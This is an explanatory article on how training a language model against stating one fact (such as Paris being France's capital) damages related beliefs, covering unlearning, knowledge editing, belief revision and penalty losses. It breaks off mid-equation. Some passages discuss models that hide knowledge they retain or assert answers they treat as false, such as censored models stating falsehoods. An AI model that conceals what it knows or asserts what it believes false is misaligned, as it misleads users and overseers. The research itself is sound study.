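# Collateral damage to related beliefs when a language model is trained against stating specific facts

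## What it means to train a model against stating a fact

Large language models learn facts from the text they train on, and a developer sometimes wants a finished model to stop stating one of them. The fact may be private, hazardous, out of date or politically unwelcome. One way to do this is to train the model a little further and penalise it whenever it states the fact. Enough of this training will make the statement rare, but it is likely to change other things too, because the model does not store each fact separately. Unintended changes to other facts, to the model's confidence or to its general behaviour are called collateral damage.

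A developer might penalise a model for stating that Paris is the capital of France. The example is artificial, but every reader knows the right answer and roughly which other beliefs should survive the training, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain or that Paris is a large city. "Paris is the capital of France" is the target fact, and an output penalty is any training signal that lowers the probability or the reward of stating it.

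### How one correction reaches other facts

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections, each with an adjustable weight. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for each possible next token (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris", a little on words like "located", and almost none on "banana". To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The network computes each sentence from its weights rather than looking it up, and it uses the same weights to answer every other question.

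Training adjusts those weights in small steps. Each step takes an example, measures the model's error on it with a formula called a loss, and changes the weights to reduce that loss. Pretraining does this on up to trillions of words, and posttraining then does it on sample conversations and human rankings of answers. An output penalty is further posttraining that makes "Paris" less likely after the question about France. The formulas for this penalty differ, and the choice matters. Because probabilities add up to one, other tokens gain whatever probability "Paris" loses, but a penalty alone doesn't specify which ones.

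Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give the arithmetic for how a step on one example moves the answer to another. Write g(Paris) for the gradient of the log-probability of "Paris" after the French question. This is a list with one number per weight, recording how fast that log-probability would rise if the weight rose. Write g(Madrid) for the matching list for "Madrid" after the Spanish question. Then, after one small penalty step of size η on "Paris":

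change in log-probability of "Madrid" ≈ −η × [g(Madrid) · g(Paris)]

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. (Ren and colleagues write the formula for a step that makes the trained answer more likely; a penalty flips the sign.) If the two answers depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and the penalty barely changes how likely Madrid is. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, the sum is large and positive, and Madrid becomes less likely along with Paris. This holds for a single small step, but the gradients change over many steps.

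In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the weight update that suppresses "The capital of France is Paris" with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two had a cosine similarity of 84%, where identical directions score 100%. This figure measures how closely the directions of the updates match, not how many questions about Madrid the model then gets wrong. They attribute the similarity to the several ways "Paris" can become less likely. The model can forget that Paris is the French capital, what "capital" means, or that the word "is" calls for an answer next, and a penalty on the output favours any of these.

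Researchers can observe some of the shared machinery inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One group of internal features represented Texas, and another, which they labelled "say a capital", made the model more likely to name a capital city. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the Texas features stayed largely the same, but the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the same circuit produced "Sacramento". Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this example may not be representative. Still, a penalty that weakened a part like "say a capital" would stop the model from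 answering "Paris", but it would also stop it from answering "Austin" or "Madrid" when those are correct.

### Hiding, losing, replacing

Suppose the penalty has stopped a model from answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The model may still use the fact in other tasks but withhold it when asked directly. If asked for a rail itinerary to the French capital, it would then give a route ending at the Gare du Nord in Paris. It may instead have lost the fact, in which case the itinerary would be incomplete or end in a random place. Or it may have learned a different answer, such as Lyon, and would send the traveller there.

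The penalty depends only on the model's output, so training does not distinguish between the different reasons a model might stop stating a fact. Even a definite wrong answer reveals little about the reason. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France could be hiding the true answer, guessing, or expressing a changed belief. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) makes the same point about tests in general, noting that a model that hides an answer can produce the same errors as one that never had it.

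Some models in public use still contain knowledge that they have been trained to hide. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trains them to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about Falun Gong or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the models often refuse, deflect or assert falsehoods. But they occasionally answer correctly, which they could hardly do if training had removed the knowledge.

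A penalty could also plausibly hide a fact by changing the model only slightly. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to be active by default in conversation, and "known answer" features that switch them off when the model recognises the subject. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball", but it sometimes expressed uncertainty when the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features. A penalty might have a similar effect on the question about France, restoring the default refusal without removing the fact.

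Knowledge can be lost in several senses. Dingeto counts it as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and concedes that light further training may still revive some of it. This standard is sensible for a deployed model, though weaker than permanent deletion. Outputs alone can't establish that a model meets it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that, after training to forget, was asked which city holds the ancient Acropolis and repeated the word "always" over and over. The probability of "Athens" had fallen to zero, a nominally perfect score, but the reply is clearer evidence of damage to the model's ability to produce language than of a missing fact. Another model in the same work scored well on forgetting an invented author but still linked his themes to Taipei, keeping the content of the original answer in different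 words.

Researchers disagree about how often this training actually removes a fact from the model. Dingeto found that the internal trace of a forgotten answer fell to the level seen for questions whose answers the model never knew, while *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the hidden layers. A model's output can be just as misleading when training replaces a true fact with a false one. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models that all asserted a given false fact but differed in how far their activations still favoured the true one.

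### What "belief" means here

Saying that a model believes Lyon is the capital of France means that its answers, its reasoning that depends on the fact, and its internal activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) all reflect that belief reasonably consistently. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) sets out the philosophical position behind this usage, called interpretationism. It holds that a system has beliefs if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, so saying that a model has beliefs does not imply that it is conscious.

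Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned the idea into tests. They trained models on false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and checked whether a model used the fact in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether it represented the fact internally as it does facts learned in ordinary training. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. One trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. It is hard to say whether the model believed the law, and the question may have no answer.

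*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes stricter conditions for the internal part: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use matters most for a suppressed fact. A researcher may be able to read "Paris" off the activations of a penalised model, but that shows a belief only if the model uses the same information to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree, which is also the right way to judge the effect of a penalty.

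Whether "belief" is a useful word for language models is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases. The cases covered screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict a model's responses from a single number per case, its inferred degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The method worked much less well for weaker models. The study tested judgements under uncertainty, which are more complex than recalling a capital city, but its result is a reason for caution in interpreting experiments on small models, which are common in the literature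 on suppressed facts.

### Facts that follow and facts that sit nearby

An implied fact follows from the target. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", then "The French capital lies on the Seine" is an implied fact, because it follows from the target together with "Paris lies on the Seine". An associated fact is related to the target but does not follow from it. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is an associated fact that shares a topic and a sentence form with the target and, as Sondej and Yang's comparison suggests, a good deal of internal structure. "Paris lies on the Seine" is also an associated fact, even though it mentions Paris, because it would remain true if France moved its government to Lyon.

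Damage to the Madrid fact is clearly collateral, because nothing in the developer's request calls for it. A change to the Seine sentence is harder to judge. A model that no longer believes the target fact should also stop believing that sentence, but a model that is only meant to avoid stating the fact can still believe it.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) formally represents a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, Capital, Paris). The ripple effect of changing the object is the set of other triplets that the model must add, alter or delete to match the new state of the world. If the object becomes London, for example, the model must also place the French capital on the Thames. The size of the ripple varies enormously. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the Colosseum's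 country and the language Rome's residents speak, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling would change few other facts.

Implied facts also matter because, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out, a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often recover it by reasoning over related knowledge. If the penalised model retains both that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital and that it is in Paris, one inference is enough to recover the suppressed fact that Paris is the capital of France.

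### Two neighbouring fields

Few experiments train a model using only a penalty for stating a single fact and then check for damage to related beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge editing and unlearning, which are similar to penalizing an output.

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer about a chosen fact while aiming to leave its other behavior unchanged. Some methods calculate a direct change to the weights that seem to hold the fact. Another, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on many generated articles and reports that treat the new fact as true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, to implant one fact. They trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices of low rank, so far fewer numbers need adjusting. The added matrices can still affect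 every prompt, so LoRA alone does not protect the model's answers about Madrid. An edit differs from an output penalty because it supplies a replacement answer. If an edit replaces Paris with London, the model has a definite answer to most follow-up questions, such as which river runs through the city, whereas a penalty only trains it not to answer "Paris".

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The developer collects a forget set, the examples whose content should go, and often a retain set, the examples whose content should stay. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal or "I don't know". They had the model Llama2-7B forget 40 real-world facts by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. The model stopped functioning, and its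 word overlap with the correct answers fell to zero on both the forget set and the retain set. When they added a term to preserve the retain set, the overlap was 0.30 on the forget set and 0.62 on the retain set.

Choosing the forget set takes as much thought as choosing the method. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing songs and books. They concluded that the choice of examples determines both what the model can unlearn and what else is damaged. To train a model against stating that Paris is the capital of France, the developer would have to decide whether the forget set should contain one sentence, all its paraphrases, or every text that treats Paris as the seat of the French government.

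Unlearning aims for more than an output penalty does. Ideally, it produces a model that resembles one that never saw the forget set, so suppressing the knowledge is not enough. In practice, some methods aim only for suppression. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods meant to remove knowledge, which typically use gradient ascent on the weights, from methods meant only to suppress it, which may instead filter the prompt or adjust the output scores. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), observes that many existing methods suppress the expression of knowledge without removing it. An output penalty aims only to suppress a fact, but it changes the model's weights, as removal methods typically do. Gradient-ascent unlearning is therefore the closest comparison for damage to associated facts, while editing is the better guide to what happens when the model gives a new answer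 in place of the penalized one.

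## Deciding which other beliefs should change

A request to stop a model from stating that Paris is the capital of France doesn't specify which of its other beliefs should change. The developer has to decide that before anyone can tell whether a change is collateral damage. Suppose the penalised model says it doesn't know where the French parliament sits. If the developer wanted the model to lose the fact, this reply may be part of the intended result, because the parliament's location reveals the capital. If the developer only wanted the model to keep quiet about the capital, the same reply is collateral damage.

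### Giving up a belief with nothing in its place

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem, called belief revision, since the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) distinguishes contraction, which means giving up a belief, from revision, which means adopting a new belief and giving up whatever contradicts it. Training a model to believe that Lyon is the French capital is a revision. Penalizing the answer "Paris" doesn't specify a new capital, so if it changes the model's beliefs at all, the change is closer to contraction.

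Contraction takes more than deleting a sentence, because other beliefs may imply it. Suppose an agent believes that the French parliament sits in the capital and that the French parliament sits in Paris. If the parliament sits in only one city, these beliefs imply that Paris is the capital. To stop believing that, the agent needs to drop only one of them, but logic alone does not determine which. The standard theory therefore adds a "selection function", which picks the best of the largest sets of beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted one. The agent keeps only the beliefs that all the selected sets share, so if the two sets in this example tie, the agent drops both beliefs about the parliament.

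One proposal for breaking such ties is to rank beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in explaining other things. An agent would then give up a single fact before a law of nature, and the location of one parliament before the general pattern that parliaments sit in capitals. But developers can't look up such a ranking in a language model, and an output penalty doesn't use one.

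Theorists also disagree about what should happen when an agent readopts a belief it gave up. Under a principle called recovery, the agent also regains every other belief it lost by giving up the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter and believes it, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should accept this, but has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. A developer who lifts a ban on stating a fact faces a similar question about whether the model should regain whatever else it lost because of the ban.

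### Why model editing inherits the problem

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that these difficulties carry over to language models. Researchers usually want to add a new fact to a model while keeping it logically consistent. Belief revision has the same aim, so its unsolved problems also apply to model editing. They list twelve open problems, which concern what an edited model should believe, how to build tests for it, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

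The problem of many possible worlds applies most directly to an output penalty. If a true statement is now supposed to be false, the world could differ from the real one in many ways. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street, and find several answers that seem about equally plausible. If Paris is not the capital of France, the capital might be Lyon, Versailles or Marseille. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

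Probability theory gives a rule for this case. Suppose a model assigns 0.98 to Paris, 0.01 to Versailles, 0.005 to Lyon and 0.005 to everywhere else, and then learns only that Paris is wrong. It should divide each remaining probability by 0.02, which gives Versailles 0.5, Lyon 0.25 and everywhere else 0.25. The result depends entirely on tiny probabilities that hardly mattered before. Hase and colleagues describe this dependence more generally as the problem of background beliefs. Two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a surprising answer after an edit may be a fault in the method or a reasonable consequence of what the model already believed. They knew of no editing study that had checked which it was.

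A training example also doesn't include the reason for the change. A person told to stop saying that Paris is the capital of France would want to know whether the statement is false, secret or unwelcome, because they would have reason to change their beliefs only if it were false. Standard editing data contain an input and a desired output, with no source or explanation, and a bare penalty provides even less information.

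It is also unclear whether a few training steps could trigger anything like rational revision. Hase and colleagues point out that models learn to predict text from a fixed body of data, which never requires them to revise a belief in response to new information. However, they also mention some evidence that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative. These difficulties concern beliefs that support the target or follow from it, not associated facts such as Madrid being the capital of Spain.

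### A test with exact answers

To measure how far edited models fall short, Hase and colleagues built a dataset for which they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. The sentences covered 100,000 facts and ten relations. They paired the relations so that, for example, where someone studied affected that person's probable occupation. They then trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

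Hase and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. This model mainly records how often each statement appears and how often, say, graduates of a given school are architects. When given new evidence, it computes the probability that a rational agent should assign to every related statement. The researchers prepared 5,000 test cases and edited the language model with rank-one LoRA. One edit changed where a writer named Grace Stone Coates had studied. The writer's most probable occupation then changed from Hollywood producer to politician in the Bayesian model, but not in the language model.

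When an edit should have changed a dependent answer, the language model always gave the edited fact correctly but got the dependent answer right only 1% of the time. Before the edit, when the old answer was still correct, it had been right 97% of the time. The average gap between the model's probability for the dependent fact and the Bayesian probability grew from 0.34 to 0.59. On questions about the same relation for other subjects, accuracy fell only from 91% to 90%. The model also often failed to accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it.

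The edits therefore did little harm to the model's knowledge of other subjects, but the model almost never updated the facts that depended on the edited one. The model was tiny and, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, had not learned what words like "not" and "or" mean even before the edits, so a larger one might do better. However, in Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits tests, edits to ordinary pretrained models also propagated poorly. Every edit in the Bayesian experiment specified the answer the model should give. A penalty provides less information, so there is little reason to expect the model to adjust the implied facts correctly, though the penalty could still disturb them.

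### What coherence requires

How much other beliefs must change depends on how strongly they support the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

Suppose the model assigns 0.98 to "The French parliament sits in the capital" and 0.97 to "The French parliament sits in Paris". Their uncertainties are 0.02 and 0.03, so the uncertainty of the target can be at most 0.05:

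P(Paris is the capital) ≥ 0.98 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.95

Now suppose training forces the target down to 0.05. The same rule then limits the premises:

P(parliament in the capital) + P(parliament in Paris) ≤ 1 + 0.05 = 1.05

The probabilities of the two premises started at a total of 1.95, and that total must fall by at least 0.90 for the model's beliefs to be coherent. If both fall by the same amount, each ends at 0.525 at most. If the first stays at 0.98, the second can be no higher than 0.07. Either way, the model must become much less confident in at least one belief about the parliament.

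When an argument has more premises, each can take a smaller share of the doubt. With five premises, each could have an uncertainty of 0.19, leaving it a probability of 0.81. But the target usually has several independent arguments behind it, such as those based on the president's residence and the location of the ministries. A separate 0.95 of doubt must be divided among the premises of each argument, unless the arguments share a premise. For a well-known fact like the capital of France, full coherence would mean lowering confidence in many other beliefs.

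Actual language models are not coherent even before editing. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should have added up to one, but the average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. A developer who finds an inconsistency after training with the penalty should therefore check whether the original model had it too.

The rule also applies to beliefs, whereas an output penalty acts on what the model says. Hase and colleagues note that a model can express uncertainty through the probability it assigns to an answer or through the words of the answer, and that researchers don't know which better reflects what it believes. A penalised model might say "Paris" only 5% of the time because it has learned to refuse, while still treating the fact as nearly certain, in which case its beliefs about the parliament don't have to change.

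### Removing a fact together with its supports

If the developer wants the model to lose the fact altogether, the supporting beliefs become part of the job. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning. Let K be the set of facts the model knows, R a set of logical rules, and U the facts that training removes. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything the rules can derive from them. Training deeply unlearns a target k if

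k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In one example, a developer wants to remove the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, the removed fact can be deduced from rules about family relationships. The developer therefore has to remove at least one of those two facts as well.

A minimal removal set breaks every such derivation, and every item in it is needed to do so. The beliefs that remain form one of the maximal belief sets from the theory of contraction, so the same ambiguity returns. Wu and colleagues created a fictional network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts they examined, their search found 6 to 17 different minimal sets, and removing a single fact could require removing more than ten.

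They trained four models on this network and tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. No combination of model and method removed 80% of a minimal set while keeping 80% of the other facts. The best, gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, kept 77% of the other facts once it had removed at least 80% of a minimal set. The methods damaged family facts more than biographical ones. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss, so the damage came mainly from also removing the facts that imply it. However, family relations imply one another unusually tightly, and a typical fact about the world may be strictly derivable in fewer ways.

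Most facts that support a belief make it likely without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* also uses the example of Paris, which hosts the Élysée Palace, the seat of the French government. These facts make it very likely that Paris is the capital but don't prove it, since the Dutch government sits in The Hague while the capital is Amsterdam. The study trained two models to forget 200 real facts and had another language model rate how strongly each fact could still be inferred from what the models still knew. In most settings, accounting for these inferences lowered the forgetting score by at least 20% compared with asking about the target fact alone.

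In the same experiments, the most thorough setting on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached a forgetting score of 0.904 out of 1, but left only 17.5% of answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Another setting scored 0.585 and left 93.6% unchanged. The choice of method can therefore reduce the trade-off, although no method consistently did well on both measures.

### Cutting the paths at the lowest cost

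*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published in September 2026, describes a method that tries to remove only as many supporting facts as necessary. The method treats facts as links between entities and looks for paths from the target fact's subject to its object. It prompts the model for facts about each entity it reaches, and adds entities that it can read from the model's intermediate activations but that are missing from the answers. Another language model then checks whether the facts on each path support the target. After discarding facts for which the original model's confidence is low, the method calculates a minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining path.

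To break every path, the method removes the set of facts with the lowest total confidence, using the model's own confidence in each fact. Suppose the model assigns 0.96 to "Paris hosts the Élysée Palace" and 0.90 to "The Élysée Palace is the seat of the French government". The method breaks this path by removing the second fact. If a separate path runs through "Paris hosts the National Assembly" at 0.97 and "The National Assembly is part of the French parliament" at 0.99, the method also removes the Assembly's location, bringing the total confidence of the removed facts to 1.87. A developer who asked to suppress one fact would now be training the model to forget three. Confidence is also a crude measure of importance, since a weakly held fact may support many others.

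The experiments targeted 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Qwen3.5-27B. A forgetting score of 1 means that training broke every supporting path, and the last column covers nearby facts that do not support the targets.

| Facts chosen for removal | Size of forget set | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.799 | 88.5% |
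| Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.926 | 74.5% |
| Targets and all supports found | 616 | 0.963 | 70.7% |

These losses are in addition to the supporting facts that the method removes on purpose, which number 136 for the minimum cut and 516 for the full set. Part of the improvement in forgetting came from training on more examples. When the researchers expanded the targets-only set to 236 examples, its score rose to 0.871 and 85.7% of nearby answers stayed the same. Choosing the supporting facts accounted for the rest of the improvement and most of the extra damage.

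The minimum cut did better with a method that also trains on a retain set. It raised the forgetting score from 0.555 to 0.883, while the share of unchanged nearby answers fell only from 94.8% to 89.1%. Removing every supporting fact can badly damage the model. With gradient ascent on Gemma4-31B-Base, it produced a perfect forgetting score, but every nearby answer changed and the model scored zero on a reasoning test. A wrong answer about any supporting fact counts as a broken path, so a model too damaged to answer correctly also gets a perfect forgetting score.

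### Silence, removal or replacement

The developer has to choose whether the model should keep the fact but not state it, lose both the fact and the beliefs that support it, or coherently believe something else. The table shows how each choice affects some related beliefs, assuming that Lyon is the replacement and that the parliament moves there too.

| Belief | Silence | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
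| Paris is the capital of France | Kept but not stated | Lost | Lyon instead |
| France has a capital | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The French parliament sits in the capital | Kept | This or the next belief goes | Kept |
| The French parliament sits in Paris | Kept | This or the previous belief goes | Lyon instead |
| The French capital lies on the Seine | Kept | Uncertain without other grounds | The Rhône instead |
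| Paris lies on the Seine | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | Kept | Kept | Kept |

If the goal is only for the model not to state a fact, none of its other beliefs should change, and any change is collateral damage. The developer accepts that a user can still work out that Paris is the capital from where the parliament sits, and must decide whether the model may state such clues. A model that answers "Lyon" while still believing the capital is Paris does more than stay silent, because it asserts something it treats as false.

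When the goal is to remove a fact, some losses of related beliefs are deliberate. The developer must list the supporting beliefs that the model may lose, choosing among several possible sets, and decide how weak a clue must be to remain. Losing a fact outside the chosen set still counts as damage. The model should also end up unsure which city is the capital, rather than confident in a wrong one.

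A developer who trains a model to replace a fact with a false one must also decide which related facts change. If Lyon becomes the capital of France, the parliament could move there too, or it could stay in Paris, just as the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam. The developer has to choose before anyone can grade the model's answers. A penalty alone can't specify these details, but synthetic document finetuning can include them in its training texts.

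Training a model on short statements that contradict a fact may be a dangerous way to replace it. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that taught GPT-2 and GPT-J models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, and then contradicted the second batch. This badly damaged the models' recall of the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated, and accuracy fell below 60% even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Adding new facts that contradicted nothing was much safer. Ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest model on such facts left about 93% of the old ones intact. These models are small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

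Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping the old belief and adding context to it, as people did when astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet. A model could learn that Paris was the capital of France until the government moved to Lyon. Such context would be accurate for a fact that has gone out of date, but for Paris the developer would have to invent the move and work out its consequences.

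## Choosing the training signal

After deciding which beliefs should change, a developer chooses the formula that training will use. Every formula in common use makes "Paris" less likely after the question about the capital of France, but the formulas differ in what they make more likely instead. If a formula doesn't specify this, the outcome depends on which other answers were already likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

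The simplest output penalty is gradient ascent. The usual loss for an answer with probability p is −log p, and raising it for "Paris" is the same as minimising

L = log p(Paris)

This loss has no lowest value, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. It also contains no term for other answers or other questions.

The effect on other answers comes from the last step of the network's calculation. The network computes a raw score for each possible token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

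p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_j is the logit of answer j, and each answer is a single token for simplicity. Raising the logit of an answer y raises log p_y at the rate 1 − p_y. Raising the logit of any other answer j lowers log p_y at the rate p_j. A penalty step of size η on answer y therefore makes two kinds of change:

penalised answer: z_y changes by −η(1 − p_y)

every other answer: z_j changes by +ηp_j

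Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to Paris, 0.20 to Lyon, 0.07 to Marseille and 0.03 to Versailles. With η = 1, penalising Paris changes the four logits by −0.30, +0.20, +0.07 and +0.03. The new probabilities are about 0.60, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.04, so every other answer becomes slightly more likely.

Suppose that later in training Lyon has a probability of 0.70, Marseille 0.20, Versailles 0.07 and Paris 0.03. Another penalty on Paris changes their logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.07 and −0.97. Lyon rises to about 0.81, while Marseille falls to 0.14, Versailles to 0.04 and Paris to 0.01. Only 0.02 of Lyon's 0.11 gain comes from Paris, and the rest comes from the unpenalised answers, Marseille and Versailles.

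Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. In a simplified network, one such step always lowers the probability of the penalised answer and raises that of the most likely other answer. Ren also describes how likely answers tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and how the effect tends to be stronger when the model is already confident or the penalised answer is already rare. This happens because each probability is a share of a total. Raising the largest logit increases that total fastest, so it is an efficient way to shrink Paris's share.

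The table starts again from the first set of probabilities and repeats the penalty on Paris with η = 1.

| Penalty steps | Paris | Lyon | Marseille | Versailles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After five steps the model gives Lyon a probability of 0.91, although no training example mentioned Lyon. A rational agent that learned only that Paris was wrong would give Lyon 0.67. The extra confidence comes from the training procedure, not from evidence about France, but a user could easily mistake it for a firm belief. If "I don't know" had been the runner-up to Paris, the same steps would have produced a model that almost always declined to answer.

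The calculation covers only one question, but the penalty also affects others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In Ren's simplified network, where only the last layer learns, another question gets the same pattern of logit changes as the original question, scaled by how much the two questions' internal representations overlap. A penalty on "Paris" could therefore also make "Paris" a less likely answer to "What is the largest city in France?", where it is correct. In a real language model, the earlier layers also change, which adds effects that this calculation leaves out.

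### Penalties that fade

Two other losses weaken the penalty as it succeeds. Unlikelihood training minimises

L = −log(1 − p)

and negative preference optimization, or NPO, minimises

L = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the penalised answer and β sets how quickly the penalty fades. For a one-token answer, both losses move the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent and differ only in a multiplier on the step. The table takes p₀ to be 0.70.

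| Loss | Multiplier | At p = 0.70 | At p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | p / (1 − p) | 2.33 | 0.03 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 2p / (p + p₀) | 1 | 0.08 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β) | 1 | 0.84 |

The step that raised Lyon's probability from 0.70 to 0.81 under gradient ascent would raise it only to 0.704 under unlikelihood training. With a small β, NPO's updates hardly weaken in this example. They would weaken sooner for a long answer, because the per-token ratios p/p₀ multiply to a tiny number.

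With small steps, all of these losses take the model through the same sequence of probabilities. By the time Paris has fallen to 0.02, Lyon is at about 0.9 whichever loss the developer chose. Fading changes only how far training goes through that sequence, so a long training run does less harm. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) cites earlier work in which NPO converged more smoothly than gradient ascent. None of these losses specifies a replacement answer, and none protects the answers to other questions unless the developer adds a term for a retain set.

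### Supplying another answer

A developer can instead train the model towards an answer a, which might be "I don't know" or "Lyon", by minimising

L = −log p(a)

The signs in the softmax step then reverse. The logit of a rises by η(1 − p_a), and every other logit falls by ηp_j, so the most likely competitor falls most. Starting from the original probabilities, one step towards "Lyon" raises it from 0.20 to 0.50 and lowers Paris from 0.70 to 0.39, while Marseille and Versailles barely change. This step takes more probability from Paris than one penalty step did and moves it to the answer the developer chose.

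This loss still doesn't specify which questions should get the new answer. Zaradoukas and colleagues describe rejection tuning, which trains a model to give a fixed refusal to every question about the target. They note that it suppresses the answers well but can teach shortcuts and leave traces of the knowledge that may resurface. One likely shortcut is to refuse any question that resembles the training questions. In Ren's experiments on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, ordinary supervised training steadily raised the probability of answering one training question with the answer to another. A model that learns to say "I don't know" to a hundred questions about the French capital might also say it when asked about the Spanish capital.

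Training a model on only one kind of response can also eliminate another kind. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that supervised training only on counterexamples reduced a model's recognition of true theorems to zero, while its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 0.13 to 0.55. Reinforcement learning then raised recognition to 0.66, above the baseline of 0.27, without any true theorems in the training data. The recovery came from how the reward treated abstention. Recognizing theorems is very different from recalling capital cities, but the result shows that a general benchmark score can improve while a model loses the ability to give one kind of correct answer.

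Direct preference optimization, or DPO, combines a penalty with a replacement. Each training example has a preferred answer y⁺, such as a refusal, and a rejected answer y⁻, such as "Paris". The loss is

L = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

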